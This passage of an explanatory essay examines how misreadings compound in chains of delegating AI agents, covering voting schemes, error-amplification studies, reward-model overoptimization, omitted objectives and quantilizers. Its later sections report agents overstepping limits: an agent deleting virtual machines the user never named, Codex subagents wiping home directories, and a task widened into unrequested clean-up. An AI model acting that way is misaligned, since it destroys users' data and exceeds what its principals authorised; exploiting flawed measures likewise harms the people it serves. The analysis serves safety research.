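As k grows, the second term vanishes and the error approaches σ·√ρ. With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, eight copies reduce the error to 3.75 points, and adding more cannot bring it below 3.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of about 0.91 between repeated answers from one model, which, with the same σ, gives a minimum error of 4.8 points.

A misreading at the top is the extreme case. If a single coordinator takes "with due care" to mean 70 when the board meant 60, all eight reviewers start from 70. Their average will be about 10 points too high, a majority will agree on the wrong level, and the best of the eight may be no better than the rest.

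### Error amplification in teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked in parallel and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that checked the workers' results, decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and peer debate. The study covered 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and kept computing budgets roughly equal.

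| Architecture | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the record of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It is hard to interpret, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent and, by the study's own count, had no coordination failures. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed tasks 1.18 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times, and that the other three kinds of team failed about as often as the single agent.

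*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the amplification figures with a theorem that assumes the whole task succeeds only if every part is right. If n agents work on separate subtasks and each fails with probability p, the whole task fails at most n times as often as one agent. A coordinator that detects errors lowers this limit. But the teams in the main experiment had at most four agents, so 17.2 cannot be the ratio that the theorem limits. The ratio between 17.2 and 4.4 is also weak evidence about coordinators. If both numbers measured failures, and failures were rare, the ratio would imply that the coordinator caught about 74% of errors. But Kim and colleagues report that teams with some form of checking made only 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

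The study's statistical model also provides little evidence that error amplification caused the poor results. When the model included other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they used their turns, amplification had no clear separate effect on success.

The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with centralised teams and to 17.0% with independent ones. The study's most robust result was that teams tended to bring little benefit when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

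The study's closest measure of lost clauses is context omission, where an agent fails to use something already established. Centralised teams had a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. A coordinator that compares results may therefore notice gaps. But in the study's formal set-up every agent starts with the task specification, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when agents receive only a restatement.

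These results bear on where a developer should put the strongest model. In a version of Kremer's theory where workers can spot a spoiled product before the next stage, the best workers belong at the end, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. On a web-browsing benchmark, centralised teams built from each of three developers' models likewise did better with a weak coordinator and strong workers than with a strong coordinator and weak workers. Putting the strongest models last is less reliable advice for a delegation tree, because the layer below usually can't tell that the coordinator has misread the request.

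The formulas for trees also assume that combining results causes no errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Collaboration Tax* by taking tasks that one agent could normally solve alone and giving each of two agents half the information. The agents could exchange messages freely. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models' success rate fell by roughly half compared with working alone, and the strongest models' rate fell less. Common failures were inventing facts that neither half contained and accepting a partner's answer without checking it.

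Every model's performance fell most on spatial tasks, such as finding a path, where one wrong step invalidates the steps after it. It fell less on questions about relations, where errors stay local. This pattern fits a weakest-link rule for spatial tasks and an averaging rule for relational ones. But performance fell least on puzzles with constraints, where errors also spread, so the combination rule can't fully explain the differences.

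### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined two of the rules in a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every one had to be right.

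MAKER gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and because repeated calls tended to make such errors on the same steps.

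If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins by a lead of v votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With p = 99% and no voting, success over a million steps is practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

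Voting has to happen at every step to work this well. If each handoff in the board's tree used three independent restatements and kept whatever at least two of them agreed on, the ban would survive a handoff 99.3% of the time and reach all eight reviewers 90% of the time. If the board instead ran three complete trees and voted at the end, at least two trees would deliver the ban to all eight reviewers only 48% of the time, no better than one tree.

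### Why interpretation is harder to vote on

Meyerson and colleagues settled nearly every question of interpretation before running MAKER. They divided the task into steps and put the same strategy into every prompt, so only the position of the disks and the last move passed from call to call. Each step had one right answer that a program could work out, so they could measure the error rate in advance on a sample of steps. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. They describe the experiment as a test of execution, not of insight into how to solve a task. They also report promising early results from a version in which agents vote on how to divide up a problem, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where the answers can also be checked.

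*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It cites MAKER as an example of the kind of checking its theory recommends, but excludes debates between language models because the models' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

Some parts of a brief, such as a deadline or a supplier's name, resemble moves in the puzzle because copies of them can be checked for an exact match. A program could compare several restatements and keep the most common version. But two paraphrases of "with due care" will rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that judgement is itself an interpretation.

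Voting also works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The puzzle met this condition, but a model may be prone to one particular misreading. Suppose the board means 60 by "with due care", but each copy has a 10% chance of reading it as 60 and a 90% chance of reading it as 70. If the system waits until one reading leads by three votes, the chance that it settles on 60 falls from 10% to 0.14%.

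## How a small misreading becomes a large loss

If a group of agents settles on a caution level of 70 when the board meant 60, the ten-point error could waste a few hours on unnecessary questions, or it could delay a contract past a deadline and lose the deal. The growth laws describe only the error, meaning the distance between what the principal meant and what the acting agent understood. The principal cares about the resulting loss, and how the loss depends on the error can change which model predicts the worst outcome.

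### Loss that rises smoothly

If 60 is the best level for the board, 61 is almost as good. Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is nearly flat, like the bottom of a bowl, and the loss from a small error e is roughly

loss = c·e²

where c sets how steep the bowl is. With errors passed on in full (a = 1), the average loss after n layers is

average loss = c·(n·σ² + n²·b²)

Noise therefore causes a loss that grows in proportion to n, and a constant bias causes one that grows with n². Suppose that an error of 10 points costs €1,000, so that c is €10 per squared point:

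| Layers (n) | Average loss from noise (σ = 5) | Loss from bias (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €250 | €40 |
| 4 | €1,000 | €640 |
| 8 | €2,000 | €2,560 |
| 20 | €5,000 | €16,000 |

Random errors average out to zero over many chains, but the losses they cause do not. For example, an overcautious review wastes time, and another review that is too lax does not recover it.

This formula gives errors in both directions the same weight. Suppose instead that each point of excess caution costs €100 in delays, and each point of too little caution costs €500 in bad contracts. Without noise, eight layers that each add 2 points cost €1,600, while eight that each remove 2 points cost €8,000. Noise alone costs about €3,400 on average, because half of the chains end up with too little caution.

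### Loss that begins at a limit

Other errors cost nothing until they cross a limit. A contract that must be signed by Friday is no worse off if the review ends on Thursday instead of Wednesday. Suppose that any caution level within 20 points of the board's 60 gives an acceptable review, and anything further away ruins it. After eight layers, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Typical error | Average loss if smooth | Chance of a ruined review |
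|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 14.1 points | €2,000 | 16% |
| Constant bias only | 16.0 points | €2,560 | 0% |
| Bias and random errors | 21.4 points | €4,560 | 39% |
| Pull towards 90 (a = 0.8), with noise | 26.3 points | €6,910 | 73% |
| Correction of half the error, with bias and noise | 7.0 points | €490 | 0.3% |

When the loss is smooth, the constant bias does more damage than noise. With a tolerance of 20 points, the bias does no damage, so noise is worse. With a tolerance of 15 points, the bias is worse again, ruining every review while noise ruins 29%.

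With the 20-point tolerance, the bias causes no failures in the first ten layers, then makes every review fail from the eleventh layer on. A developer who tested the chain at a depth of eight and counted only failures would get no warning of this.

### Loss from one irreversible action

A single mistake can cost more than all the others together. Suppose the board's brief has 20 clauses, and losing any of the first 19 costs €1,000. The 20th bans calls to suppliers, and a call costs €1 million because it ruins a planned lawsuit. At 95% fidelity per layer, each clause is missing from 34% of briefs after eight layers, so losses from the 19 ordinary clauses average about €6,400. If an agent that never received the ban calls a supplier one time in ten, losing the ban adds about €34,000, which is 84% of the total expected loss.

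A missing ban does no harm until an agent does something the ban would have prevented, so Xu and colleagues call a run with a lost restriction and no reserved action a near miss. A run is less likely to remain a near miss the longer the work continues. If the agent has a 1% chance of calling a supplier during each contract, it has a 98% chance of making at least one call over 400 contracts. The expected loss from the missing ban is then about €330,000.

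The office tasks in *MASDRIFT* have this structure. Of the 1,915 actions that users reserved, 99.0% were irreversible. An agent asked to draft a referral letter, for example, could also see the tool that faxes it, so often only the user's restriction kept the agent from going on to the irreversible step.

Corrections by later layers also help less when agents act along the way, because they can fix the brief but not actions already taken. Even if each layer corrects half the error it receives, between 1% and 2% of eight-layer chains contain a reading more than 20 points off, and an agent may act on that reading before a later layer corrects it.

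### What happens to a value that the objective omits

A lost clause can do more harm than its absence suggests, because the agents may use up whatever it protected. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a principal who values several features of the world and an agent whose objective mentions only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources. If the agent keeps optimising and its plan converges, every feature the objective omits ends up at its minimum.

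Suppose the board's agents have 100 hours for covering contracts and for checking them carefully, and the board values the review at the product of the two. The review plan starts with 20 hours for each, leaving 60 unused. A layer then drops the clause about careful checking, so the agents maximise coverage alone:

| Stage | Coverage | Checking | Value to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 hours | 20 hours | 400 |
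| Agents use the spare hours | 80 hours | 20 hours | 1,600 |
| Agents take hours from checking | 99 hours | 1 hour (the minimum) | 99 |
| Best plan for the board | 50 hours | 50 hours | 2,500 |

The incomplete objective helps at first. The review's value falls only when the spare hours run out and covering more means checking less. A test that stopped after the second stage would show that the agents had quadrupled the review's value.

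This outcome requires that the principal prefer more of every feature to less, and that the features compete, so that giving up some of one makes room for another. The agent must also be capable and persistent enough to exploit that trade-off. The principal's welfare can fall arbitrarily low only if the harm from losing the omitted feature also outweighs any benefit from the freed resources.

Many clauses in a brief don't meet the second condition. If the clause about fonts disappears, an agent still gains nothing by using the wrong font. The ban on contacting suppliers does meet it, because a call could quickly settle a doubtful term. The tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that such prohibitions are also unusually likely to weaken in a handoff. If so, the clauses most likely to disappear are among those whose loss does the most harm, and average fidelity understates the danger.

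Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave unchanged every feature the objective doesn't mention. In the example, the agents could then use the 60 spare hours but not the 20 hours for checking, and the value would stay at 1,600. The second is to let the principal update the objective as the work proceeds. If the board noticed after the second stage that checking had become scarce, it could ask for 30 more hours of checking and bring the value to 2,500. The board has to notice which feature now needs attention and update the objective before the agents do serious damage. A principal who hears only a summary from the top of a long chain may not notice.

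### Pushing too hard on an imperfect measure

An objective can also fail when it includes everything that matters but measures it imperfectly. Suppose a checker scores several restatements of the board's brief and sends the highest-scoring one down the chain. With more restatements to choose from, the chosen one is more likely to be good, but also more likely to score well because of a flaw in the scoring.

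Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They treated one reward model as the true standard, trained other reward models on its ratings, and then optimised a language model's answers for the imitation scores. The imitation score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the gain in the true score followed

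gain = d·(α − β·d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

For the best of N answers, d² is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.2 for ten drafts. If ten were the best number of drafts, choosing from about 740 would remove the whole gain. Larger imitation models and more training data reduced the decline. But the models are old, and a reward model was used in place of human judgement, so the fitted constants can't be applied to a current relay.

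How quickly selection goes wrong also depends on how often the score contains very large errors. Suppose that drafts vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. A draft that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points above average in true quality. Suppose instead that one draft in a thousand gets 100 extra points by mistake. Among several thousand drafts, the winner is almost certain to be one of these, and it is barely better than an average draft.

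Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) made this argument precise in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before, even under a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimisation continues to help. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring, but independence is hard to satisfy. In the contract review, every hour moved from checking to coverage raises the measure and lowers the quality it omits, so optimisation does harm even without extreme scoring errors.

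More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports the system card's warning that the model could be overly persistent and assume it may do anything not explicitly prohibited. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-deleted coding workspaces. It pursued the goal of removing three machines but disregarded which three the user had named. The case doesn't involve a numerical score, so it is closer to an omitted objective than to the effect that Gao and colleagues measured. OpenAI said serious failures remained uncommon, but this habit would be dangerous in a relay. If a prohibition were lost as the task was passed along, an agent with this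 habit would assume the prohibited action was allowed.

### The Codex deletions of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that the model, which he was using in Codex, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to Xu and colleagues, he had asked it to clean up one project directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a review subagent reportedly gave the wrong value to $HOME, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory. It then ran a command that began deleting Shumer's home directory and everything in it. He stopped the process, but too late to save most of his files.

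OpenAI confirmed such deletions. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most often, Codex was running with full access to the computer, automatic review off and no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files an agent can change. The model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and said they should not happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

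These accounts do not establish that the limit to one project was lost in a handoff. Sottiaux's explanation concerns the command that the model ran, not the instructions that one agent gave another. The subagent may have understood exactly which files to remove and then pointed the command at the wrong place, which would be an execution failure with no interpretive error.

Accounts also differ on how the agent got so much access. Xu and colleagues write that the user's request had never authorised it, whereas Ticong reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. Both can be true, since a setting can give an agent access to the whole computer even when the request covers only one directory.

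Ticong also reports a similar account from another developer, Joey Kudish, that comes closer to a misreading spread through delegation. Kudish said the model completed his task correctly, then began a clean-up he had not requested, in which a subagent received an incorrect or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. If he is right, the lead agent widened the task before delegating it, and the faulty path widened it further. Path errors can be unusually damaging because a path that loses its last part points to the parent directory, so one missing word can extend a deletion from one project to all of them.

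The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to the size of the misreading behind it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a user who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test environment contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. While clearing it out, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The instruction was clear and the agent apparently tried to follow it, but it did not recognise that the folders were pointers.

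### Weak optimisation, caps and conservative choices

All of these losses can be avoided. An agent that optimises less has less opportunity to exploit a flaw in its instructions, and often gives up little. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping halfway to the peak gives 75% of the maximum gain. In the example with 100 hours, agents that stopped once they had used the spare time would leave the board with 1,600 instead of 99.

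Jessica Taylor (2016) gave this idea a formal guarantee in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from the actions a trusted person might ordinarily take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by the imperfect measure and picks at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level. If ordinary choices lead to a disastrous call to a supplier once in 10,000 reviews, choosing from the top 10% raises the risk to at most one in 1,000.

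The guarantee weakens with depth, because mild optimisation at every layer can compound into strong optimisation over the chain. If each of eight layers picks from the top half of the restatements that an ordinary layer would write, each can double the risk. In the worst case, the risk for the whole chain is 2⁸, or 256, times the ordinary level, which turns one in 10,000 into about 2.6%.

Caps on the damage work however long the chain is. If the review agent can only draft messages to suppliers and a person has to send them, losing a ban along the chain wastes at most the time it takes to reject a draft. Backups also limit the damage, and Kudish recovered his files from them. Ticong recommends requiring separate approval for deleting files. OpenAI later changed Codex to verify the target of any deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted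 User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of press reports.

A cap works only on losses that someone thought to limit, and a board that leaves a clause out of its brief may leave out the matching cap too. Telling the agent to leave everything unmentioned unchanged avoids this problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the list of features is known. In practice, almost any useful work changes something the brief does not mention, so a developer still has to decide which changes the agent may make without asking. If the agent asked about every change, losses would stay small, but answering could take the board longer than reviewing the contracts itself.
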